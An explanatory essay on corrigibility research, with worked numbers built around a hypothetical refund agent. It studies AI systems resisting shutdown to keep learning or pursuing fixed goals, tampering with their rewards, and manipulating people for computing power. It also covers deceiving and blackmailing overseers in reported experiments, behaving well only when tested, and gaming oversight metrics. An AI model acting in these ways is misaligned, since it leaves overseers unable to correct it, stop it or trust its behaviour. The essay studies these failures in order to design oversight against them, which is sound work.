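In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a way that a machine's own objective could give it a reason to accept correction. Their machine tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the machine off.

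Suppose a machine assigns probability 0.6 to an act being worth +10 to the person overseeing it and probability 0.4 to the act being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine waits for her decision and she never makes a mistake, she will allow the act when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Waiting is therefore the best option, even though the machine rates the act as probably good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the act being good and some to its being bad.

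The machine gains from waiting only because her decision gives it information about the act. Acting at once is worth 2. If she approved 60% of proposals at random, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If she approved everything, waiting would also be worth 2, so the machine would have no reason to prefer asking.

Real people fall somewhere between faultless and random. If a person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the act is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10, or 6 − 10e.

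| Her chance of error | Value of waiting | Best choice for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | Wait |
| 10% | 5 | Wait |
| 25% | 3.5 | Wait |
| 40% | 2 | Waiting and acting are equal |
| 50% | 1 | Act |

The break-even point of 40% is also the machine's estimate of the chance that the act is bad. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, a machine that would otherwise act gains by waiting only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A machine that is 99% sure the act is good gains by waiting only for a person who errs less than 1% of the time. A machine that is certain has a reason to wait only for a person who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They don't regard deference as always desirable, and say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool to show the child a big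 red off switch.

The refund agent decides 999 requests in 1,000 correctly. If its confidence matched its accuracy and its gains and losses were equal, it would gain from asking a reviewer only if the reviewer erred less than once in 1,000 requests. The stakes are unequal when the agent deletes accounts. If a wrong deletion did 100 times as much harm as a correct one did good, the agent would gain from asking any reviewer who erred less than about 9% of the time. By its own calculation, the agent would then do better to ask about irreversible acts and carry out routine ones without asking.

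Giving a reviewer better evidence can give the machine more reason to defer to her. Suppose a reviewer who sees only a one-line summary makes the wrong choice 45% of the time. In the first example, waiting for her is then worth 1.5, and the machine does better to act without her. If also seeing the customer's history and the agent's log cuts her error rate to 10%, waiting is worth 5. The records an investigator would use afterwards can therefore also make human oversight more worthwhile before the machine acts.

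These figures use a constant error rate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err more often when less is at stake. In their formula, a person allows an act worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how unreliable she is. If β is 5, she errs about 12% of the time when the stake is 10 and 45% of the time when it is 1. A tired reviewer might not follow this pattern, so the company would have to measure its reviewers' errors. The model also leaves out any loss from waiting. If the delay caused a loss of 1 in the first example, the highest error rate at which waiting was worthwhile would fall from 40% to 30%.

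### What the person and the machine each know

In the original game, the person knows everything the machine knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption and found that giving the person more information can make the machine ask her less often, even when she is perfectly rational.

In one of their examples, an assistant has some code that should delete files from a person's computer. Only the assistant knows whether the code is of type A or type B, and only the person knows which of three versions of the operating system she has. All six combinations are equally likely. The table gives the value of running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

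| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the person can see only whether her version number begins with 1 or 2. Under the best plan, the assistant always asks, and she approves only if the number begins with 2. This plan's average value is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

If she can see the full version number, the best plan is instead for the assistant to run type A code without asking and ask only about type B, which she refuses on version 1.0 and approves on the other two. The average value rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the assistant kept asking about everything.

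Under the new plan, she learns from being asked that the code is of type B. She also has the full version number, so she can avoid the one combination that does serious damage. She is better off on average but has less control, because the assistant sometimes does a little damage on version 1.1 without her approval.

If the person knows everything the assistant has observed, or the assistant can tell her all of it, then always asking is among the best plans. If the assistant knows everything she has observed, it never needs to ask. Between these extremes, giving the person more information, giving the assistant less, or letting the assistant communicate a little more can each reduce how often it asks. Garber and colleagues show only that such cases exist, not that better information usually has this effect. The effect can also occur when the person ignores what the question reveals, and better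 information can then leave her worse off.

If a company wants an agent to follow a rule every time, such as getting a person's approval before each deletion, it should enforce that rule in the software around the agent. It can't assume that an agent that weighs the benefits of asking will always ask, or that giving the reviewer a better screen will make the agent ask more often.

### When the machine is wrong about what matters

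The machine in the off-switch game has the right goal and reasonable beliefs about it, but a real machine might have neither. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines systems that must infer the values of the person they assist. Such a system has an incentive to follow a shutdown instruction as long as the instruction gives it information about which actions are valuable. Carey shows that errors in the reward model its programmers give it can remove this incentive.

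The earlier numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a programming mistake makes the machine assign probability 1 to the act being worth +10, when the correct probability is still 0.6. It then calculates an expected value of 10 from acting and 9.9 from waiting for a person who errs 1% of the time, so it acts. If the act were certain to be worth +10, she could only stop it by mistake, so the machine has no reason to accept her correction even though its programming mistake makes that correction necessary.

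Making a system uncertain helps only if it is uncertain about the thing its designers got wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine a system whose goal is to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and whose programmers expect to correct it by expressing their displeasure. The system might investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people, because it has no doubts about the goal. The refund agent might be unsure whether customers prefer speed or courtesy, but if every possibility it considers treats a payment as a success, it will never conclude from a stop order that it is paying too many people. Even a well-designed system that learns people's values may lose some of its reason to defer as it becomes more certain of them.

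### Ranking deference above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions for corrigibility across all environments of a certain kind. In these environments, an agent that maximises the discounted sum of one reward can shut down, after which it receives 0 for ever. It can also tamper with its reward, replacing every later reward with a constant more than twice the highest genuine one. Some states that people regard as catastrophic also earn it a positive reward.

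Suppose genuine rewards are at most 1 per step and the agent values a reward at each step at 90% of the same reward one step earlier. Without tampering, it can earn at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. Shutting down earns 0 and tampering earns more than 20. The agent will avoid shutting down whenever it expects a positive return from continuing, and will tamper if it can.

The theorem covers a whole class of environments, and it implies that choosing a better single reward won't guarantee corrigibility in all of them. A particular agent with a single reward may still accept correction, and a developer can change the environment by keeping the reward mechanism out of the agent's reach.

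Nayebi's alternative has five objectives, in order of priority:

1. Wait for approval before acting.
2. Leave the off switch as usable as it would otherwise have been.
3. Say only what is true.
4. Avoid large or irreversible side effects.
5. Do the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five, with gaps between the weights large enough to preserve their order. Suppose the task is worth between −1 and +1, any side effect incurs a penalty of 1, and the weights are 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1. These satisfy Nayebi's conditions. The deference objective gives +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval. An agent that waits scores at least 8 − 4 − 3 − 1 = 0, even if it does badly on everything else. One that acts without approval scores at most −8 + 4 + 1 = −3, however well it does the task.

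The weighted sum is still a single number, but most of it now depends on behaviour that keeps people in control, and the task's value is capped. In the single-round proof, the assistant can only act, wait or switch itself off, and none of these moves lets it tamper with its reward. Nayebi relies on developers to hard-code the system's objectives and adds a penalty for changing them. He also proves limits on what anyone can verify about an agent after an attacker has modified it, which restrict what an audit can establish.

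A real system would have to learn the five objectives from data, and would learn them imperfectly. Nayebi shows that the chance of a violation in one round is at most a constant times the total error. With the weights above, the constant is 5/3, and the total error is the planning error plus four times the error in the learned score. If the planning error and the score error are each 0.01, the chance of a violation is at most about 8%. The real figure could be much lower, but an 8% limit is too weak a guarantee for a company whose agent handles 10,000 requests a day.

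The limit also rises quickly as the agent takes more steps. Without a further restriction on the size of rewards, the proof applies to this example only if the agent values each step at less than a third of the one before. Such an agent gives very little weight to anything five steps ahead. With a discount just below one-third, the limit for five rounds is about 121 times the limit for the first, so the errors would have to be tiny for the guarantee to be useful.

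In 2025 Nayebi called the framework implementable and suggested ways to measure each objective in language models, such as testing factual accuracy to measure truthfulness. The version published in February 2026 is more cautious, describing the framework as a guide to what developers should estimate and not a ready-made solution for current language models.

An agent that always waited for approval would also send the refund company all 10,000 requests a day, so the company would have to reserve this ranking for account deletions and other irreversible actions.

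### Somebody has to notice

An agent that waits, tells the truth and stops on command can still do harm. Nayebi proves with two examples that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent. In one, the agent's act is worth −2, switching the agent off is worth −1, and the overseer approves everything. The agent asks for permission, receives it and does the harm. In the other, the agent disables its off switch and then does something that is always slightly useful, so it benefits people but isn't corrigible.

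Switching off also does harm in the first example, but the result would still be −2 even if switching off were worth 0, because the overseer never chooses it.

Carey and Everitt identify three conditions that together ensure an agent is beneficial, which corrigibility alone does not. An agent is *obedient* if it always shuts down when someone tells it to. The person is *vigilant* if she orders a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she should expect continuing to be worse than stopping. The agent is *cautious* if shutting it down is expected to leave people no worse off than an acceptable baseline. When all three hold, the person's expected outcome is at least as good as that baseline.

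Each condition prevents a different failure. Without caution, an agent could make itself indispensable, so that even a vigilant person wouldn't stop it. The refund company would create a similar problem if it dismissed everyone who knew how to process refunds by hand. Without vigilance, nobody would tell the agent to stop, even though it would obey.

Suppose the refund agent saves $6,700 a day in staff time, but on one day in 50 a fault misdirects all of its payments. If nobody notices until the end of the day, each fault costs $500,000, and the agent loses the company about $3,400 a day on average (0.98 × $6,700 − 0.02 × $500,000). If someone notices and halts it within an hour, the fault costs about $21,000, and the agent gains the company about $6,100 a day on average. The agent is equally obedient in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from having someone watch it, with records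 current enough to show her the fault.

A person could be vigilant by ordering a shutdown at every opportunity, but then the agent would be useless. Carey and Everitt point out that better information about what the agent will do lets the person be vigilant with fewer unnecessary shutdowns. Their guarantee concerns the expected result, so some individual decisions can still go badly wrong. It also allows some kinds of manipulation if the agent does enough good to offset them. In their example, an agent cures cancer but also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. The guarantee also requires constant supervision, which they acknowledge may be impractical. They discuss systems that shut themselves down when people would want them to, but such systems have to know what people want without asking.

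### Testing whether the system complies

Carey and Everitt define obedience in terms of behaviour, which makes it easier to test than a condition about incentives. A tester can order a stop and see what happens without examining the model's internals. Carey and Everitt also distinguish obeying every possible stop order from obeying those people actually give. An agent that has never received a stop order automatically meets the weaker standard, so a perfect compliance record could mean that nobody has tried to stop it.

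The refund company should sometimes order the agent to stop as a test, including in the middle of a task. If the agent passes all of 300 such tests, its true failure rate is probably below 1%, because an agent that failed 1% of the time would pass them all only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). This calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real emergency stops. If the agent can recognise a test, or never has much at stake during one, the tests are weaker evidence of how it would respond in an emergency.

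A published rate of compliance with stop commands is hard to interpret without the number of trials and a description of the conditions. Readers also need to know whether any agents the system had started also stopped, and whether the system accurately reported what it had already done. Corrections need a separate test. For example, after a company changes an agent's rule for approving refunds, it should check that the agent follows the new rule on requests that weren't in the retraining data, and still does a month later.

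### Who should be able to correct it

A system that accepts every correction will serve whoever controls it. A dishonest manager at the refund company might tell the agent to refuse valid claims from customers who are unlikely to complain. A perfectly corrigible agent would accept the change, whether it came from the manager or from a thief who had taken over the manager's account. The off-switch game leaves this problem out because the machine and the person have the same goal and the act affects nobody else, whereas the refund company's customers would lose refunds they were owed.

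One reply is that an AI system can accept correction without obeying every instruction. An agent could refuse to cheat customers and still not resist a manager who then switched it off. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is compatible with this reply, since it asks the model not to undermine *appropriate* human mechanisms for overseeing AI. That duty is narrower than a duty to do whatever an overseer asks, and a stolen account would not count as an appropriate mechanism. But somebody has to decide which mechanisms are appropriate. If the model decides, people can rely on it to accept correction only as far as they can rely on its judgement, and they want to be able to correct it because its judgement may be wrong.

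This reply also protects less against retraining than against bad instructions. If the agent refuses to cheat customers, the manager may be able to retrain it until it agrees, and a corrigible agent would accept the retraining.

The company can reduce the danger by separating the power to stop the agent from the power to change it. If the agent is cautious in Carey and Everitt's sense, stopping it should do little harm, so many employees could be allowed to stop it. Changing its objective could do far more harm, so the company could require two people to approve each change and keep a record that neither can alter. An investigator could then examine a correction like any other decision, and the manager would have to answer for it.

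Sometimes the power to correct a system has to belong to someone outside the organisations that use it. A comment on Christiano's essay describes an AI that enforces an agreement between two parties. A party that could correct the AI could escape the agreement. A reply suggests giving the power to a judiciary, which could correct the AI even if courts were too slow and expensive to enforce the agreement themselves. People would still have to design a trustworthy judiciary, but they have more experience with that than with designing trustworthy AI systems.

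A system that could resist a bad controller could also resist a good one it had misjudged. It is safer for the refund agent to accept authorised corrections, because courts and regulators can hold a dishonest manager to account. The case for unconditional corrigibility is much weaker if a system is powerful enough to put its controller beyond the reach of the law.

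## Using later judgements to complete an unfinished objective

Stopping the refund agent ends its mistakes but doesn't show what it should have done. Suppose the company told the agent to settle claims as quickly as possible, and the agent refuses a claim for a broken lamp without opening the customer's photographs. It has broken no rule, because nobody thought to write one about photographs. If a reviewer upholds the customer's complaint, the ruling shows something about the company's aims that its instructions left out.

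The agent can learn from the ruling only if it treats its instructions as incomplete. Two methods of value learning start from that assumption.

### Treating the stated objective as evidence

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a machine. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the person's values, but only she knows those values. The machine starts with a probability for each set of values she might have and revises these probabilities as it watches her act.

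Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers people's goals from their behaviour, but it assumes that they act as if nobody were learning from them. In the cooperative version (CIRL), the person has a reason to teach. In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. If she considered only her own output, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02 to her. A machine that started with no information about her preferences would infer that she much prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth only 1.00, but a machine that treats her choice as teaching will make 50 of each, worth 50.

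It may be worth ten minutes of a reviewer's time to explain which part of the decision in a $50 dispute was wrong, if her rulings will train the refund agent and it will apply the explanation to thousands of later claims.

CIRL problems take a lot of computation to solve. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computational complexity by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the person be perfectly rational. In their larger problems, the simulated people still acted in ways that taught the machines their objective, and the machines did better by recognising this.

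In the other method, the system learns from an objective that somebody has written down. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on dirt and grass, but it later encounters lava. An objective that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in her tests as the one she wrote, so the robot can't infer from her choice whether lava should be penalised. It should consider both objectives possible and, if it is cautious, avoid the lava.

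The method assumes that a designer whose true objective is w* writes down the objective w with probability proportional to exp(β × V). V is how good the resulting behaviour would be, judged by w*, in the situations she had in mind, and β measures her skill as a designer. The robot then infers the likely values of w* from w. In small simulated worlds, a robot that took its objective literally drove through the lava, while one that combined this inference with cautious planning avoided it, even when the designer had built no lava detector.

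Suppose every claim in the company's tests of the refund agent was so simple that a quick decision was also an accurate one. The company might then have written "settle claims quickly" even if it also valued accuracy, so the instruction is poor evidence that it doesn't. It could give the agent more evidence of what it wants by writing separate objectives for simple, disputed and expensive claims. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines separate objectives by treating each as independent evidence of a single underlying aim.

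### Why contracts and objectives have gaps

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem with contracts for decades. A complete contract would specify what a worker receives for every action in every circumstance, but nobody can write one. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) match the reasons for gaps in contracts with reasons for gaps in the objectives of AI systems.

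| Reason for the gap | In a contract | How it might affect the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Limited foresight | The parties don't think of every circumstance | Nobody thought about photographs |
| Cost | Another clause would cost more than it is worth | The company writes no rule for a rare type of gift card |
| Terms that nobody can implement | A court couldn't verify whether someone had complied | Engineers don't know how to specify "treat loyal customers fairly" |
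| Planned revision | The parties expect to renegotiate | The company expects to rewrite the objective after a month |
| Planned completion by a third party | A court will fill the gap if there is a dispute | A reviewer will rule on disputed refusals |
| Strategy | One party conceals what it knows | An advanced agent might hide its errors so that nobody rewrites its objective |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty objectives are routine and largely unavoidable. Some of the economic advice for handling them applies before any dispute. For example, paying teachers by test scores can draw their effort away from goals that are harder to measure. If the refund company can measure the agent's speed but not its accuracy, it may do better to reward speed less strongly.

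People also rely on institutions to fill gaps in contracts. Suppose someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room, under a contract that doesn't mention the vase that later appears in her path. She walks round it, knowing that if she breaks it, her employer may charge her or fire her, and she may feel ashamed. In effect, the contract contains an implied term about vases, which a court could enforce. A robot that is rewarded only for moving boxes has no such term in its objective and knocks the vase over.

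Value learning and accountability after deployment are most closely linked when a third party is meant to complete the objective later. The parties to a contract may deliberately leave a gap because a court will know more once a dispute arises than they do when they sign. The refund company could likewise leave its agent's objective for damage claims partly unspecified. When a customer disputed a refusal, the reviewer would judge an actual case, with the photographs and the agent's log in front of her. Her ruling would decide whether the customer should get a refund and supply a missing term for the next claim.

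### One upheld complaint

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose a research agenda rather than an algorithm, but a simple example shows how an agent could learn from a ruling. Suppose the refund agent assigns probability 0.7 to the company valuing only speed and 0.3 to it valuing both speed and accuracy. When a customer complains that the agent ignored her photographs, a reviewer would uphold the complaint with probability 0.1 if the company values only speed and 0.8 if it values both.

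The reviewer upholds it. The probability that the company values accuracy is now

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77.

This is enough to change what the agent does. If opening the photographs is worth +1 when accuracy matters and −1 when only speed does, the ruling raises the expected value of opening them from 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 to about 0.77 − 0.23 = +0.54.

A dismissed complaint is also evidence, and would have lowered the probability from 0.3 to about 0.09. The company should therefore tell the agent about dismissed complaints as well as those that reviewers upheld. If it passed on only the upheld ones, the agent would learn to be more careful than the company wanted.

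The ruling's value as evidence depends on the reviewer. If she would uphold the complaint with probability 0.7 even when the company valued speed alone, her ruling would raise the agent's estimate only to 0.33. A second upheld complaint would raise an estimate of 0.77 to about 0.96, but only if the two rulings were independent. If the same reviewer based both rulings on the same misunderstanding, the second would add almost no evidence.

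The agent also has to know what the ruling was about. Carey describes a system that can't distinguish a better action from a worse one. It watches a person repeatedly choose the better action, predicts her choices perfectly as far as it can tell, and then always performs the worse one. If the refund agent's log recorded every refusal as "refused", whether or not the agent had looked at the photographs, the agent could make the same mistake, and it wouldn't learn to look at them from any number of upheld complaints.

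### Errors that nobody disputes

Customers complain only about errors they notice and dislike. If the agent refuses a valid claim, the customer may complain, but a customer who receives $50 by mistake probably won't. An agent that learned only from complaints would learn to avoid wrongful refusals but not mistaken payments, so it would gradually pay more people who weren't owed anything.

An agent can also misinterpret silence. Whether a customer complains depends on her patience and how much she has lost, and hardly at all on whether the company privately values accuracy, so if she says nothing, the agent's estimate should stay at 0.3. An agent that counted her silence as a dismissed complaint would lower it to 0.09.

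The company can get some of the missing evidence by sending reviewers cases that nobody has disputed. A random sample of these is unbiased but contains few errors. At the agent's error rate of one in 1,000, reviewers who check 50 decisions a day would find an error about once every 20 days. The company would learn faster by also choosing claims for which the two possible objectives lead to different decisions. It would have to tell the agent how it chose these claims, or the agent might treat them as typical.

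### The error that comes before the ruling

A court case about a contract usually concerns one transaction, but the refund agent may repeat the same mistake many times before anyone rules on it. If the agent ignores photographs from ten customers a day and a ruling takes 30 days, it will have mishandled 300 claims by the time it receives the ruling.

One possible reply is that the refund agent could predict later judgements, as the worker does when she walks round the vase without waiting for a court to tell her that breaking it was wrong. With its original estimates, the agent would expect a reviewer to overturn a refusal like the lamp customer's with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31. If it counts each refusal that a reviewer would overturn as a loss of $5, its expected loss is $1.55. If opening the photographs would avoid that loss at a cost of $0.50, the agent should open them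 before anyone has complained.

The agent should count every refusal a reviewer would overturn if asked, not just those that customers dispute. Otherwise it could lower the count by making the complaints form hard to find.

Predicting later rulings works best for disputes that resemble earlier ones. When nothing comparable has happened, the agent has to be cautious, as Alice's robot is when it avoids the lava, but avoiding everything unfamiliar can make it useless. A prediction is also not enough to justify a permanent deletion, because no later ruling can undo it.

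### Rulings that conflict

CIRL involves one person with one set of values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention groups of people with competing aims only as a possible extension. The refund company's own reviewer might dismiss the complaint about the lamp because the company cares most about speed, while a consumer ombudsman upholds it because the customer was owed her money. If the agent treated both rulings as equally reliable reports of the company's values, it would raise its estimate from 0.3 to only about 0.43. It would conclude that the evidence was mixed, although the two adjudicators were applying different standards.

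Collecting more data can't settle whose standard should prevail. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that any coherent measure of social welfare requires a collective judgement about which values to pursue, so some people's values will inevitably lose out.

Contracts often deal with this by naming the court that will hear disputes in advance. The company could similarly give the ombudsman the final say on what customers are owed, and its own reviewer the final say on how much time the agent should spend. The agent would then learn about two separate questions, each with someone who has the authority to answer it. The ombudsman might still be wrong, but a dissatisfied party would know where to appeal.

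In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of incomplete contracts to large language models, which developers commonly train on people's preferences between pairs of answers. They see the gaps in a model's objective partly as an opportunity for a range of the people the model affects to help shape its behaviour. They deliberately leave the technical design to others.

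### When the system thinks it has learned enough

An agent that defers to people because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned what it wanted to know. *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that it may even resist shutdown before then, because it expects to learn more.

Suppose an AI thinks its proper goal is either P or Q, with equal probability. Pursuing the right one is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, so guessing now is worth 5 on average. If people shut the AI down, they will pursue the right goal themselves, less efficiently, for a value of 7. Between these two options, the AI prefers to be shut down. But it could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue it. If the delay reduces the value by 1, this option is worth 9, and the AI will resist shutdown.

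Its resistance is disastrous if people want neither P nor Q. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the colour. When people try to shut it down, it asks for their favourite colour and continues making paperclips.

Making the AI believe that it can't learn its goal by watching people is an obvious repair, but it removes the AI's reason to defer, because the AI then has no reason to think that people would pursue the goal well after shutting it down.

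The 2022 essay also reports an exchange between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the CIRL paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute had published the objection. Russell replied that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. He argued that if they left out people's exact values but included something 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the benefit, probably much more than they could achieve on their own. He added that an AI would keep observing without permission only if doing so was guaranteed to be harmless.

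Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when it expects the drawbacks of gathering more evidence to outweigh the benefits, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule people now know how to write would settle on values far from human ones. Even an AI produced by a perfect rule wouldn't let people correct it, although they would have no need to.

The disagreement is largely about whether designers can include something close enough to the truth among the possibilities the AI considers. Carey's work on programming errors gives some support to the pessimists. In one of his games, a machine has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function, and in half of those cases it causes a loss of 50 whatever anyone tells it. The best possible outcome otherwise is a gain of 2, so the 5% chance of disaster makes the expected result negative. Adding a shutdown button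 doesn't help if the faulty machine can ignore it. Hard-coding the machine to obey raises the expected result to 0.9, but the result becomes negative again if the machine can gain by avoiding the situation in which people could press the button.

Carey's remedy is a small, separate shutdown module that is simple enough for engineers to verify and works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong. The system must also have no incentive to remove the module, which nobody has yet fully achieved. The alternative is to rely on value learning itself, but the known guarantees for that depend on strong assumptions. Carey and Everitt prove that a CIRL system will shut down when it should, but their conditions include that the system knows everything the person has observed and that the person never orders an unnecessary shutdown.

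An AI system doesn't have to defer to people on everything. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the requirement not to prevent shutdown requests only in specified circumstances, because different circumstances may call for different behaviour. The refund company could let the agent stop asking about photographs once it is confident enough about them, while still requiring it to accept any authorised order to halt.

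Even an agent that never resists shutdown can become too confident to learn quickly. After five independent upheld complaints, the refund agent would be more than 99.99% sure that the company valued accuracy. If the company then decided that only speed mattered, the agent's estimate would fall below one-half only after seven dismissed complaints in a row. CIRL treats people's values as fixed, so the agent would regard the first few dismissals as noise. The company could give old rulings less weight, or have an authorised person reset the estimate when the policy changes.

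An overseer might also monitor how often the agent asks for help. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI's willingness to seek human input could be a sign of its alignment, since a badly aligned system loses more when people intervene. But they warn that a system could exploit a simple count of requests by asking only about decisions on which it already agrees with people.

### Law and norms as a source of missing terms

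The company's rulings will accumulate slowly, but law and social norms already settle many of the questions that customers might raise. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need to draw on both. They think programming in a list of norms would be as impossible as writing a complete contract, so an AI would instead have to predict what the relevant community would condemn and count that against an action. For example, breaking the vase might be right if the boxes contain urgent medical supplies, but wrong if the patients consider the vase sacred. This is different from learning individual preferences, because a customer may want a refund that everyone else agrees she isn't owed.

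In *Learning from Learning Machines*, LaCroix and Bengio (2020) argue that precise rules are a poor way to convey such norms to anything that maximises a reward. The best result under a set of rules often lies at the limit of what they allow. If the law gave the refund company 14 days to pay a valid claim, an agent that maximised the company's interest income would pay every claim on the fourteenth day. Any mistake in the rules then leads directly to harm. LaCroix and Bengio prefer broad principles that people interpret, which means relying more on later judgement. They acknowledge that the mathematical result they cite holds for linear problems but not for all others.

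*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed proposal for using law. It proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law even when the people they work for tell them to. Earlier scholars tended to assume that programmers would have to translate each law into code. Current models can read statutes and court decisions, so a future agent could look up the law, keep up with changes to it and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

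O'Keefe and colleagues intend this to complement liability, especially where liability is weak. Legal immunity often protects governments and their officials from lawsuits, so they may never be held accountable for unlawful acts. An agent that refused to commit such acts would help prevent them where the threat of a lawsuit can't. At the refund company, such an agent might refuse the dishonest manager's order to reject valid claims.

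In the comments on *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier post on the idea, its author said that an AI needn't follow every law, and guessed that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously obeyed the law than among agents that ignored it. A commenter objected that an AI that followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. The objection assumes that the AI has learned the right people's preferences, and not those of a dishonest manager who prefers to break the law.

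Hernandez Delgado (2025) makes a more serious criticism in *The Law-Following AI Framework*. An agent that follows the letter of the law may find loopholes. To follow its spirit, the agent has to work out what the law is for, which brings back the disputes about values that the proposal was meant to avoid. Laws can also be out of date, reflect the biases of powerful groups or conflict across borders.

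Law has an advantage over values in general because courts have the authority to settle arguments about its spirit. An agent can learn something definite from a ruling even if the judge had to make a moral judgement to reach it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) therefore looks to legal principles and methods as well as rules.

But a better-defined goal doesn't make an agent more likely to pursue it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents won't follow the law by default, and Hernandez Delgado finds no technical argument in their work that teaching agents to obey the law would be easier than teaching them good values. She points to experiments at Anthropic in which capable agents used deception and blackmail, often despite explicit prohibitions, and warns that an agent might obey the law only while it was being tested. She would therefore continue to monitor agents after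 deployment and restrict what they can do.

The law will also leave many of the refund company's questions open. It may require the company to pay valid claims, but it is unlikely to specify how long an agent should spend looking at a photograph of a lamp. The company still needs its own reviewers and customer complaints to work that out.

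## Testing whether human overseers can intervene

A reviewer's ruling can improve the refund agent, and a manager's order can stop it, only if one of them notices a problem in time to act. To intervene, an overseer needs information about what the agent is doing, the competence to recognise a mistake, time to respond, the authority to overrule the agent, and a stop mechanism that works. If any one of these is missing, the overseer may be unable to intervene. If each were present in 90% of emergencies, independently of the others, all five would be present in only about 59% (0.9^5).

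### Approving, watching or reviewing samples

The company could have someone approve each of the agent's decisions before it takes effect. Reviewing 10,000 decisions a day at 30 seconds each would take about 83 hours, which is more than ten people could do in eight-hour shifts without a break. At $20 an hour, the reviewers would cost about $1,700 a day, more than three times what the errors cost. If they wrongly overruled 1% of the agent's sound decisions, they would also spoil about 100 a day.

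Approval makes more sense for account deletions, which are rarer and permanent. If the agent proposed 40 deletions a day and each check took five minutes, one reviewer could check them all in three hours and twenty minutes. The reviewer could also be given more options than yes or no. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's service for building agents offers simple confirmation for straightforward actions and a second mode in which a person can change an action's details or add context before it goes ahead.

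For faults that build up quickly, the company could have someone watch the agent and give her the power to stop it. A fault that misdirected every payment would cost about $350 a minute. If she took ten minutes to notice it and five to decide what to do, and the halt took two more minutes to take effect, the company would lose about $5,900. The company can rehearse such a fault without warning her and time each step. But she would be looking at totals, so she wouldn't see a single wrong payment of $50.

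Reviewing a sample of 50 past decisions a day takes only 25 minutes. The review comes too late to stop the errors in the sample, but the company learns from it how often the agent is wrong and about what.

### A test with planted errors

You can tell almost nothing about how carefully a reviewer works from her approval rate. The agent is right 999 times in 1,000, so a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of its decisions, and one who never read them would approve 100%.

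The company can tell the two apart by planting known errors in an agent's output. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend planting such errors and treating each miss as a reason for a break, a change of task or retraining. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

Suppose the company plants 200 errors and its reviewers catch 150, or 75%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.06, so the true catch rate is probably between 69% and 81%. Even if reviewers checked every decision, they would miss about a quarter of real errors, or two or three of the ten the agent makes each day.

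This holds only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. For example, reviewers might have caught 95 of the 100 planted errors that were wrong amounts, but 55 of the other 100, which were refusals that ignored a customer's photographs. If four-fifths of the agent's real errors are such refusals, the reviewers catch only 63% of its errors (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.55).

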